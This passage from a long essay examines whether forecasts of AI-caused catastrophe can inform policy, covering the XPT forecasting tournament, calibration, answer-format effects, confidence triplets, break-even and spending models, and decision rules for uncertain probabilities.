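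Critics reply that an unprecedented event can be highly predictable. If astronomers on a planet that had never suffered an impact saw a moon-sized object approaching, they could predict extinction from physics alone. Critics also complain that Narayanan and Kapoor don't address the arguments about AI systems themselves, such as those behind Carlsmith's chain of premises. Both points are fair, but the astronomers rely on a theory that has passed many other tests, while Carlsmith relies on his own judgement of how likely each premise is.

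*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that even a good argument gives a probability only on the assumption that the argument is sound. By the law of total probability, the full estimate must average the risk if the argument is sound and the risk if it isn't, weighted by how likely each case is.

Suppose a calculation puts a risk at one in a million but has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, in which case the risk is 1 percent. The total risk is then about 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the possible flaw.

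Suppose an argument puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10 percent and has an even chance of being flawed. The total risk is then 5 percent plus half of whatever the risk is if the argument fails, so it could be anywhere from 5 to 55 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters who allow for such errors must be guessing, because no model can estimate the risk if the model itself is wrong. That seems right, but finding a flaw in the argument only removes the reason for the 10 percent figure. The risk is then unknown, which doesn't mean it is small.

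### What the forecasters said

That leaves judgement. The most thorough attempt to collect it is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. They gave their probabilities, explained them and tried to persuade one another, with money as an incentive. Narayanan and Kapoor report these estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

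| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The median expert's estimate is about eight times the median superforecaster's. A precaution that is worth taking only if the probability exceeds 1 percent would be justified on the expert's estimate but not on the superforecaster's. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI taking over critical systems by persuading their operators.

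Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing clues about the future by Bayes' theorem. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. They support the second explanation by reporting that participants who were strongly concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how high other people's long-term forecasts would be.

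Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high overall, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The tournament provides some evidence of this. About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. Critics object that the essay lists only the biases that raise estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge others but leave them aside, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That principle determines who has to justify a policy, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

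### Could a record expose an exaggerated risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record isn't enough reason to trust forecasters who can't explain their numbers, because it can't show whether they exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event, but G never gives a number below 1 percent. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F and G would each have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95 percent chance of scoring better under the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, each would have to make about a trillion.

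The numbers are this large only if F and G forecast different events, because luck in the outcomes then swamps the small difference in skill. If they forecast the same events, they get identical scores wherever they agree, and the luck cancels. A similar calculation then gives roughly 100,000 questions under either score, but only the 1 percent where F and G disagree matter, so about 1,000 questions on unlikely events would be enough. Around five of those events would happen, while G's forecasts imply ten.

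An institute could collect 1,000 such questions. A floor of 1 in 10,000 would require about 100,000 questions, because the number needed grows as the risk shrinks, as it does for the bound on rare harms. So a record can show that someone exaggerates ordinary small risks, but only if it contains many questions with known outcomes. Someone who judges small risks well in general may not also judge the risk of AI extinction well.

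Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score pushes uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range, because the penalty is infinite if an event happens after a forecast of zero. They explain more exactly in a note that the forecaster does best to report the mean of the range. Someone who thinks the risk equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent should report 5.05 percent. This is the right number for an expected-value calculation, even though it may look inflated, because the calculation has to average over both possibilities.

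Nobody can score forecasts about 2100 yet. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe existential risk as a field with slow feedback on accuracy and few good proxies for long-run outcomes. One response is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the answers of other skilled forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. They warn that the published medians from the first tournament may now anchor everyone's forecasts. The method also can't detect a distortion all the forecasters share. For example, if every member of a panel reported the square of the true probability, each could predict the others perfectly.

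### Forecasts of progress and forecasts of catastrophe

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check whether the more accurate participants held particular views about long-term risk. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions, on subjects from bioweapons and renewable energy to AI benchmarks. The correlations between accuracy on these questions and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

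Accuracy may still matter for judging long-term risk. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which makes a correlation with accuracy hard to find. Many questions also concerned unlikely events that did not happen. This rewarded caution and is part of why individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change. Accuracy on such questions can't show who would foresee a sharp break with the past.

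The groups did differ on AI progress. Four questions covered three benchmarks for language models and when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7 percent, and domain experts 24.6 percent. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 percent. If the four results were independent, the probability of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'. But all four probably resulted from rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

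The experts were also the group more worried about extinction, so this supports their 3 percent estimate, but only in part. The probability of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI is, by the product rule, the probability that someone builds the AI times the probability that it then causes a catastrophe.

Faster progress raises the first factor, the probability of advanced AI by 2100, which can't exceed 1. This alone could raise a superforecaster's estimate of catastrophe from 0.38 to 3 percent only if they had started with a probability of at most 13 percent for advanced AI by 2100. In the institute's 2026 survey of its expert panel, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Someone who starts from 80 percent can raise their estimate of catastrophe by at most a quarter this way. Earlier arrival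 could also increase the second factor, the probability of catastrophe given advanced AI, by leaving less time to prepare, but no benchmark result measures that.

The panel's answers support the same conclusion. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, so the groups nearly agree on timing. Their disagreement in the tournament about extinction probably had more to do with what advanced AI would do than with when it would arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of milestones can be useful because forecasters can build a track record on them, though they complain that some milestones mean little. They agreed with a 96 percent forecast on the website Metaculus of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by exam performance.

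Short-term questions can help settle the dispute about catastrophe only if the two camps expect different answers, because an outcome that both thought equally likely is no evidence for either. Morris reports that the camps expected the same answers to many of the tournament's questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) therefore use the debate about AI risk to test a way of finding more informative questions, in which experts draw up simple networks of linked events.

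### Does calibration carry over?

People often give weight to superforecasters' estimates of AI catastrophe because of their records on other subjects. This makes sense within a forecasting competition. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* finds that personality and ability measures help predict who will do well when there is little record, but that past performance becomes the stronger predictor as results come in. This leaves open how well past performance predicts accuracy on questions unlike those in the competition.

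Calibration carries over to a new kind of question only if events that a forecaster gives a probability of q happen as often among the new questions as among the old ones. The overall record may not show whether they do. Suppose a forecaster has answered "10 percent" 1,000 times. Of these questions, 990 were about ordinary events, 99 of which happened. The other ten were about unprecedented technologies. The overall frequency is 9.9 percent if none of those ten events happened and 10.9 percent if all of them did. The forecaster looks well calibrated in both cases, even though 10 percent may be badly wrong for unprecedented technologies.

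For a forecaster's record on other questions to support an estimate of AI catastrophe, the forecaster would need evidence of similar quality and a similar way of turning it into numbers. Superforecasters acquire their calibration on questions with short horizons and a history of similar events, where they can correct their course, according to Cosmos Institute. Estimates of AI extinction get no such correction. The size of the number also matters, because a good record on forecasts between 20 and 80 percent is little evidence that a forecast of 0.38 percent is calibrated. The way the question came up matters too. People ask about AI extinction because they already fear it, and forecasters who have learned how often such alarming questions resolve "yes" may or may not be right to apply that rate here.

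Some evidence suggests that forecasters can show skill over long periods. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. But the study covers only things that change slowly and rarely, a deliberate choice to give forecasters a fair chance, and AI fits that description poorly. The superforecasters gave low probabilities to the four AI results, which is direct evidence that skill in one field may not carry over fully to another.

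The superforecasters' calibration on elections and wars therefore doesn't give the error rate for an estimate of extinction. But this doesn't show that their median is worse than the experts', since a general habit of resisting dramatic predictions might still serve them well.

### The subjectivist answer

Subjectivists reply that a probability doesn't have to be based on a frequency. In their view, it is a person's degree of belief given the evidence. It has to be coherent and change in the right way when new evidence arrives. Someone can think there is a 50 percent chance that a meeting will waste their time without having a record of past meetings.

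Cosmos Institute objects that such a number can't be wrong about the world. If someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30 percent, neither a catastrophe nor its absence would show that they were mistaken. The same is true of a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow. Weather forecasters can still be tested because they make thousands of comparable forecasts, as the essay recognises when it describes calibration as a property of a forecaster's whole policy. The objection therefore depends on the lack of a reference class for AI catastrophe.

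The essay also claims that nothing could settle a dispute between someone at 95 percent and someone at 50 percent, since both are coherent. Each number is coherent alone, but people who hold views about AI also hold views about many other events, and the rules of probability connect them. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, puts the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1 percent, and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These estimates are inconsistent, because the possibility of the attack alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, so the sceptic's original estimate should have been at least ten times as high.

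Suppose a more worried person gives the attack a probability of 80 percent and catastrophe a probability of 10 percent, which would rise to 10.2 percent after an attack. To be coherent, they must lower it to 9.2 percent if no attack happens. An attack is 80 times as likely on the worried person's view of AI as on the sceptic's, so if one happened, it would be strong evidence for the worried person's view. Yet their estimate of catastrophe would barely change whether or not an attack happened. Evidence can therefore help us choose between general views of AI long before it settles the probability of catastrophe.

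This works only if people agree on what the events are. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* argues that even a perfect simulation of every atom in some future year would leave open whether that arrangement counted as "doom", and recommends forecasting agreed precursors instead. The tournament dealt with part of this problem by defining extinction as a fall in the population to 5,000 or fewer. Carlsmith's "existential catastrophe" includes a permanent loss of human control, which people could survive, so his 5 percent and the tournament's 3 percent are estimates of different events.

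The estimates also depend on what people do to prevent the catastrophe. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that one can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody tried to deflect them, but AI has no such baseline, because companies make their products controllable for commercial reasons anyway. A decision maker needs the probability with a given precaution and the probability without it. Morris therefore proposes that forecasters estimate the probability separately for each policy.

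Under the subjectivist answer, a person may use "10 percent" as a probability in their own decisions if they have considered the evidence and would accept what the number implies. Other people don't have to adopt the number, because coherent people with different starting points can read the same evidence differently. Cosmos Institute concludes that such a number is either a rough heuristic, unfit for expected-value calculations, or a serious input that has to meet stricter standards. This leaves out a useful middle position, since a number that is right within a factor of ten can be enough to make a choice whose threshold lies well outside that range.

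### How much the answer format matters

The subjectivist answer assumes that people have a fairly definite degree of belief and report it. A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute casts serious doubt on that assumption for members of the public. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, as a percentage. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, from a coin toss (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. The last column gives the ratio of the two medians.

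| | Any extinction | Extinction caused by AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6% | 3% | 0.50 |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% | 0.38 |
| Graduates, percentages | 5% | 2% | 0.40 |
| Graduates, "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million | 0.50 |

The graduates' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The first answer is 400 times a threshold of 1 in 20,000, and the second is 1/1,500 of that threshold.

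The two risks stayed in the same order, but this is weak evidence that rankings survive a change of format, because AI extinction is one kind of extinction and reversing the order would be a logical mistake. The more interesting result is that AI's share of the risk changed so little and was similar for experts and superforecasters. A ratio of medians may not match the ratio a typical person would give, and the comparison covers only two risks. Still, the pattern would make sense if people had some idea of how risks compare with one another but almost none of how they compare with an event that is certain to happen. Their estimates could then help divide a fixed budget between AI and other dangers, but not help decide how large the budget should be.

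The experiment changed the answer format and also added a list of examples, several of them very unlikely, which may have pulled the answers down. Percentages may have pulled the earlier answers up, since people who see a percent sign tend to think of numbers from 1 to 99. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" riskier than "5%", and "10 in 200" riskier than "1 in 20". If "1 in X" makes a risk feel larger, people expressing the same mild worry will choose a smaller chance. That would also push the answers down, though surely not by a factor of 600,000.

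Experts who had already thought about the question, and superforecasters, who are used to odds, would probably change their estimates much less. Nobody knows how much less, but even a tenfold change would be larger than the gap between the two groups' medians. The experiment has not been repeated with either group, so the tournament's medians have not yet passed a basic test for being probabilities.

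Policymakers may use the numbers just as loosely. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her estimate of 15 percent as optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would call an estimate optimistic at about a thousandth of that. They conclude that experts express vague fears as precise numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears.

Morris notes that people tend either to ignore very small probabilities or, when asked about them, to treat them as much larger than they are. One of the institute's proposals is to ask people whether a risk is higher or lower than a reference risk, such as being struck by lightning. This is the wheel method, with natural events in place of sectors. The institute also planned to test whether skilled forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and to measure their accuracy in simulated worlds where the true probability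 is known.

### Confidence triplets

The numbers might also vary because a single percentage has to represent two things, the balance of the evidence and its amount. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes asking experts about these separately. An expert gives three numbers that add up to 1:

[C, N, I] = [certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, ignorance].

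Lohn explains them with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Your triplet for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The strength of the evidence for a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is C, or 1/6. Plausibility, which is whatever the evidence doesn't rule out, is 1 − N, or 4/6. The probability is C/(C + N), or 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

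Two experts who both answer "25 percent" may mean very different things. One might have the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] and the other [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where the numbers stand for evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and uncertainty. The first expert claims to know everything relevant, while the second admits to knowing almost nothing. People can also disagree less than their estimates suggest. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the risk at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. Triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group would produce those estimates, and the groups would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. Lohn doesn't claim that this is what they thought, and notes that their stated reasons suggest they also differed about the evidence for it.

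The distinction matters when an analyst combines estimates with a standard method such as Dempster's rule. Suppose two independent experts give certainties of 0.15 and 0.2 that a catastrophe will happen. If the remaining 0.85 and 0.8 represent ignorance, the combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.32. If they represent belief that no catastrophe will happen, the result is 0.042, because each expert supplies strong evidence against catastrophe. An analyst who has only the two original numbers can't tell which result is right.

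Asking the additional questions takes little effort and would probably clear up some disputes. But Lohn concedes that the new numbers "are both attempts to quantify the unknowable", and that different ways of combining them can give strange and conflicting results. The probability also depends on the method chosen to convert them. For the expert who knows almost nothing, C/(C + N) gives 0.25, while splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes gives 0.499.

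Triplets don't avoid the problem of scale either. An expert may be able to judge that the evidence against catastrophe is stronger than the evidence for it without a unit for measuring either. If the triplet is [0.1, 0.3, 0.6], the probability is 0.25. If C and N only rank the strength of evidence, their squares, 0.01 and 0.09, would rank it equally well, but the probability would be 0.1.

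## Expected-value conclusions that survive an uncertain scale

People who trust the order of a set of risks, but not the numbers attached to them, can still use expected value if they can limit how those numbers might convert to probabilities. Suppose the review body learns that the true probability of harm is its program's score raised to some power between 1/2 and 2. A score of 0.2 could then mean any probability from 0.04 to about 0.45.

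### Break-even analysis

If every admissible probability is above the body's threshold, holding the system has the higher expected value under every admissible translation of the score. If every admissible probability is below the threshold, releasing it does.

With a threshold of 0.05, the body should hold a system that scores 0.3, because the probability of harm is at least 0.09, the square of the score. It should release a system that scores 0.002, because the probability is at most about 0.045, the square root of the score. In general, it should hold any system that scores above about 0.224 and release any that scores below 0.0025. These bounds don't settle the cases in between.

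A precaution that prevents only a fraction r of the loss has a higher threshold, C/(rL). If holding a system prevented half the harm, the body would need a probability of harm above 0.1 to justify holding it.

Break-even analysis needs a limit on the probability of harm, and a ranking alone often doesn't supply one. If the body knows only that harm is less likely than safety, the probability of harm could be as low as zero. The body can set a limit without a full estimate by making a single judgment about whether harm is more or less likely than a spun wheel stopping on a sector of known size.

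### Larger stakes and smaller probabilities

A larger loss lowers the threshold for holding a system. If the loss is 20,000, the threshold is 1 in 20,000, and the body should hold every system that scores above about 0.007. Many cases that were undecided at the smaller loss can now be decided.

However, the scores that remain open now span a much wider range. With a loss of 20, the highest open score is about 90 times the lowest. With a loss of 20,000, the open scores run from 0.0000000025 to 0.007, a factor of about 2.8 million. The smaller a score is, the larger the factor between its square and its square root, so uncertainty about the translation matters most for the tiny probabilities that become relevant when the stakes are huge.

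The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that large stakes make the exact probability less important. He says a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, whatever the other 99 percent implies. He applies this to the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If that is true, preventing a catastrophe now could secure an enormous future.

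Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, replies that the 1 percent needs an argument. The versions of the hypothesis that support the highest values combine several strong claims, for example that the risk per century will fall by four or five orders of magnitude and stay low for a million years or more. Many competing stories about the long-term future exclude one another, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. One of his examples is a "time of carols", in which everyone has to listen to endless Christmas carols, and he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

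Everyone in this dispute agrees that a time of perils is more likely than a time of carols. They disagree about how much more likely, which can't be determined from the ranking alone. If 10⁴⁰ future lives depend on a hypothesis, its expected value is 10³⁸ lives at a probability of 1 percent, but 10¹⁰ lives, roughly the number of people alive today, at a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Thorstad adds that one can't assume a probability of 1 percent very often in a single argument. If the argument needs a dozen uncertain claims, each with a probability of 1 percent given the ones before it, the probability that all of them are true is 10⁻²⁴.

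Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that he was only explaining how expected value works. He offered the 1 percent figure as an illustration for readers who find it reasonable, and he wasn't trying to persuade people who think the probability is negligible. That reply is fair, but it doesn't establish what the probability is.

Some writers would ignore probabilities below a cutoff. Thorstad cites proposals of about 10⁻⁵ from Condorcet, 10⁻⁶ from Borel and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ from Bradley Monton. But applying a cutoff also requires knowing the score's scale. A catastrophe with a score of 0.0001 falls below Borel's cutoff if its probability is the square of the score (10⁻⁸), but above it if its probability is the square root (0.01).

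### Break-even with ordinary stakes

Another way to avoid tiny probabilities is to count only losses that governments already count. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies much more spending on catastrophic risk. They think this analysis is a better guide for democratic governments than arguments about the far future, which would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

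In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones works out a break-even condition for such spending. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. In his main case, the risk is 1 percent, it arrives in ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. After allowing for discounting and the years people will have lived by then, Jones values the removable risk at 0.6 of a year's GDP. He multiplies this by the effectiveness of spending, which is 5 in the main case, to get 3. Spending nothing is best only if this product is below 1.

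The product is proportional to the risk, so spending breaks even at a risk of about 0.33 percent. If spending is only a fifth as effective, the break-even risk rises to about 1.7 percent. So whether a 1 percent risk justifies any spending depends on how well the spending works.

Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that people don't have to put the risk at 90 percent to want action, because even 1 percent justifies economically large measures. This holds in his main case if 1 percent is a probability. If it is only a score, and the true probability might be the square of that score, the risk could be as low as 0.01 percent, and the best amount to spend would be zero. The score would have to be at least 5.8 percent to guarantee a risk above a third of 1 percent. Even the AI experts' median of 3 percent in the forecasting tournament, which covers the whole period to 2100, is too low.

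The best amount to spend depends even more closely on the scale:

| Risk without spending | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

Everyone who puts the risk between 0.5 and 2 percent would agree that a government should spend something, but their best budgets differ by a factor of almost three. Jones also ran ten million simulations with the risk spread evenly between 0 and 2 percent and the other inputs varied too. The best spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. He gave no value to future generations in these runs, and when he counted future people equal in number to those alive today, the share of simulations with no spending fell to 15 percent.

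### Comparing two interventions

A government often has to choose between two interventions that both pass the break-even test. Each one's benefit is a difference between two probabilities, and ranking the probabilities correctly doesn't determine which difference is larger.

Suppose two equally bad risks have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10. One programme would cut the first to 0.45, and another, at the same price, would cut the second to 0.06. The first programme is better because it removes 0.05, while the second removes 0.04. Now suppose the government has only scores, each the square root of the true probability.

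| | Probability before | Probability after | Cut | Score before | Score after | Apparent cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First programme | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.707 | 0.671 | 0.036 |
| Second programme | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.316 | 0.245 | 0.071 |

The scores rank all four levels of risk correctly, but subtracting them makes the second programme look twice as good. The government can meaningfully subtract the scores only if they are on at least an interval scale.

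The order of the scores is sometimes enough to show which of two programmes prevents more harm. If one programme cuts a risk's score from 0.5 to 0.1 and another cuts an equally bad risk from 0.4 to 0.2, the first cut covers the second's whole range and more. The first programme therefore prevents more harm under every increasing translation of scores into probabilities. If neither cut covers the other's range, either programme could prevent more harm, because the translation could rise steeply in the part that only one of them removes.

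Programmes that act on the same risk always pass this test, because they start from the same level of risk. The programme that leaves the least risk is therefore the one that reduces it most. This means a correct ranking can identify the best of several equally expensive ways to reduce AI risk. It can't show whether that programme is better than one aimed at pandemics, or whether a more effective programme is worth the extra money.

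The government can avoid subtracting scores by scoring the proposition "the catastrophe would happen without this programme but not with it" for each programme. If the programme never causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, the probability of this proposition equals the cut in risk. The scores would be the square roots of 0.05 and 0.04, or about 0.224 and 0.2, which put the programmes in the right order. But people may judge such propositions much less reliably than they judge the risks.

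### A comparison that depends on ratios

Some comparisons also hold because the uncertain scale cancels out. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI laboratory that divides its computing power among research on stronger models, safety research and paying customers. A regulator who wants more computing power for safety research must take it either from customers or from research on stronger models. The second option slows progress, which gives safety research more time but delays the services that finished models could provide.

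The answer depends on what share of the laboratory's computing power will serve customers once that research is complete. In the main case, taking computing power from customers gives up less if that share is above 63.5 percent, and taking it from research on stronger models gives up less if the share is below. This threshold is the same whether the probability of catastrophe without the policy is 75 percent or 25 percent.

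It stays the same because Gan works with the hazard, the chance of catastrophe per month if none has happened yet. If H is the hazard added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is

1 − exp(−H).

A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of 1.39, and 25 percent to 0.29. Multiplying every month's hazard by a constant multiplies the hazard that each source of funding removes by the same constant, so the ratio between those reductions doesn't change.

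The size of the benefit depends on which case is real. The best of the tested policies that take computing power only from customers cuts H by nearly half, which lowers the probability from 75 to 51 percent in one case and from 25 to 14 percent in the other. A regulator who is unsure which case is real can still choose the source, but can't yet say how much the policy is worth paying for, because it prevents more than twice as much expected loss in the first case.

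The result also holds only for translations that multiply the hazard by a constant. If the true hazard were the square of the assumed one, the more dangerous months would gain weight and the ratio could change. The threshold also depends on other assumptions. It falls to 38.2 percent if safety research is a tenth as productive, and rises above 100 percent if the regulator lets customers give up three times as much service. In the latter case, research on stronger models is always the source that requires the smaller sacrifice.

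### Does the exact probability of catastrophe matter?

*Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy*, a forum post, applies break-even reasoning to the whole field. "P(doom)" is a common name for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The post argues that a 1 percent probability this century would be enough to make AI the most important existential risk, since nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers each seem to be below 1 percent. Locating the number between 1 and 99 percent would therefore change priorities very little. The post also asks readers to name a project they would fund at 90 percent but not at 5 percent.

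The argument combines a ranking with a lower bound, and both could be right while the conclusion about priorities is wrong. One commenter points out that the largest risk isn't always the best one to work on, because the benefit depends on how much people can reduce it. The post's author accepts that this seems more useful to know, but mistakenly suggests that reducing a risk from 10 to 1 percent and reducing it from 99 to 90 percent both increase the expected value of the future tenfold. Each change adds 9 percentage points to the chance of survival, which multiplies it by 1.1 in the first case (from 90 to 99 percent) and by 10 in the second (from 1 to 10 percent). If survival has the same value in both cases, the two changes are equally good.

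A commenter who works on prioritization disagrees more strongly, and would rather have widely credible estimates of the risk than billions of dollars to reduce it. Such estimates would help set budgets and show whether some policies do good or harm. The commenter's example is whether to race to build advanced AI, which could raise the risk of an accident but lower the risk that someone else builds it first and misuses it.

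Suppose a delay would halve the probability p of a catastrophic accident but add a 5 percent chance that a rival gets there first, with a loss one fifth as large as the catastrophe. The delay then prevents p/2 catastrophes in expectation and adds the equivalent of 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 2 percent. It does net harm if p is 1 percent and a lot of good if p is 10 percent, although both numbers are in the range that supposedly makes no difference. Caution alone doesn't tell anyone which option to choose when both are dangerous, so it isn't enough to reply, as the author does, that in a perfect world even a 1 percent chance of extinction would make everyone very cautious.

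After another commenter objected that people don't even agree on the order of magnitude, the author accepted that "precision beyond order-of-magnitude" better described what doesn't matter. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* asks whether decision makers need even that much precision, or only need to know whether the number is above some threshold. It mentions that Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent, and doubts whether this changes what he would recommend. For a single yes-or-no decision, the change matters only if the threshold lies between the two estimates, but for a budget like the one in Jones's model, almost any change matters.

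People could make such decisions easier by reporting their uncertainty. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, another forum post, advises most people to give a range instead of one number, and to be no more precise than they can justify. If someone gives a range of 3 to 30 percent, only the decisions whose threshold falls within that range remain unsettled.

### Averaging over translations

A Bayesian would object to leaving the translation from scores to probabilities open, because someone who is unsure about it can give each possible translation a probability and average the results.

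Suppose the body knows that a score of 0.2 is either the probability itself or a number that it should square to get the probability, which would be 0.04. If it thinks the two equally likely, the average is

½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.12.

The expected loss from release is 4 under one translation of the score and 0.8 under the other, which averages 2.4. Because expected loss is proportional to probability, using the average probability of 0.12 gives the same result (0.12 × 20 = 2.4). That probability is well above the 0.05 threshold, so the body should hold the system.

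The objection is that the conclusion now depends on the weights, though sometimes this hardly matters. If w is the weight on 0.2, the average is 0.04 + 0.16w, so the body should hold the system whenever w is above 1/16. Few people who take both translations seriously would give either of them a weight below 1/16. But if the loss from holding a system is 2 instead of 1, the threshold is 0.1 and w must be above 3/8. Two reviewers with weights of 0.3 and 0.5 would then disagree about whether to hold the system, and the ranking gives neither of them a reason to change their weight.

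The weights matter most for small scores. A score of 0.001 could mean a probability of 0.032 under the square root, 0.001 at face value, or 0.000001 under squaring. With equal weights, the average is about 0.011, and 97 percent of it comes from the square root. If the square root's weight falls to 1 percent and the other two share the rest equally, the average falls to about 0.0008. Yetter-Chappell's 1 percent is a similar weight, but it applies to a model of the future rather than to a way of translating scores into probabilities.

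The median is much more stable. It is 0.001 with either set of weights, and the middle number in a set stays in the middle under any increasing translation. In a note to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may be closer to what people mean by their "true belief". However, reporting the median leaves out most of the expected loss when that loss comes mostly from a small chance that the probability is high.

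With a record of outcomes, the weights soon depend more on data than on opinion. Suppose the body starts with equal weights on 0.04 and 0.2, and systems that score 0.2 prove harmless one after another. If the systems are independent, each harmless one multiplies the odds of 0.04 over 0.2 by 0.96/0.8, or 1.2. The average is still 0.052 after 14 harmless systems, but it falls just below 0.05 after 15, and the body should release the next one. Simeone describes this approach as suitable when an agent has data and can assume a model with a few unknown parameters. It needs less data than methods with weaker assumptions, but it can stay wrong if the assumed model is wrong. AI catastrophe has no record of outcomes, so only indirect evidence can change the starting weights.

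Averaging also shows how much it is worth to learn which translation is correct. With equal weights and the original threshold of 0.05, the body holds every system that scores 0.2, at a loss of 1 each. If it knew the translation, it would still hold these systems if the probability were 0.2, but it would release them if the probability were 0.04, at an expected loss of 0.8 each. The average loss would then be 0.9, so the information is worth 0.1 per system. This supports the commenter who would pay a great deal for credible estimates, provided that the estimates could change a large decision.

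### Rules for a set of probabilities

People who find the weights arbitrary can keep the whole set of admissible probabilities and use a decision rule that needs no weights. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare three such rules in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*.

- Worst-case expected value, which they call Γ-maximin, finds each option's lowest expected value across the set and chooses the option for which this is highest.
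- Maximality, the rule behind the running-average test, rejects an option only if a single alternative beats it under every probability in the set.
- E-admissibility keeps an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set.

All three agree with ordinary expected value when the set contains one probability. They also reject an option that does worse than some alternative under every admissible probability, and none can lead a person to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose.

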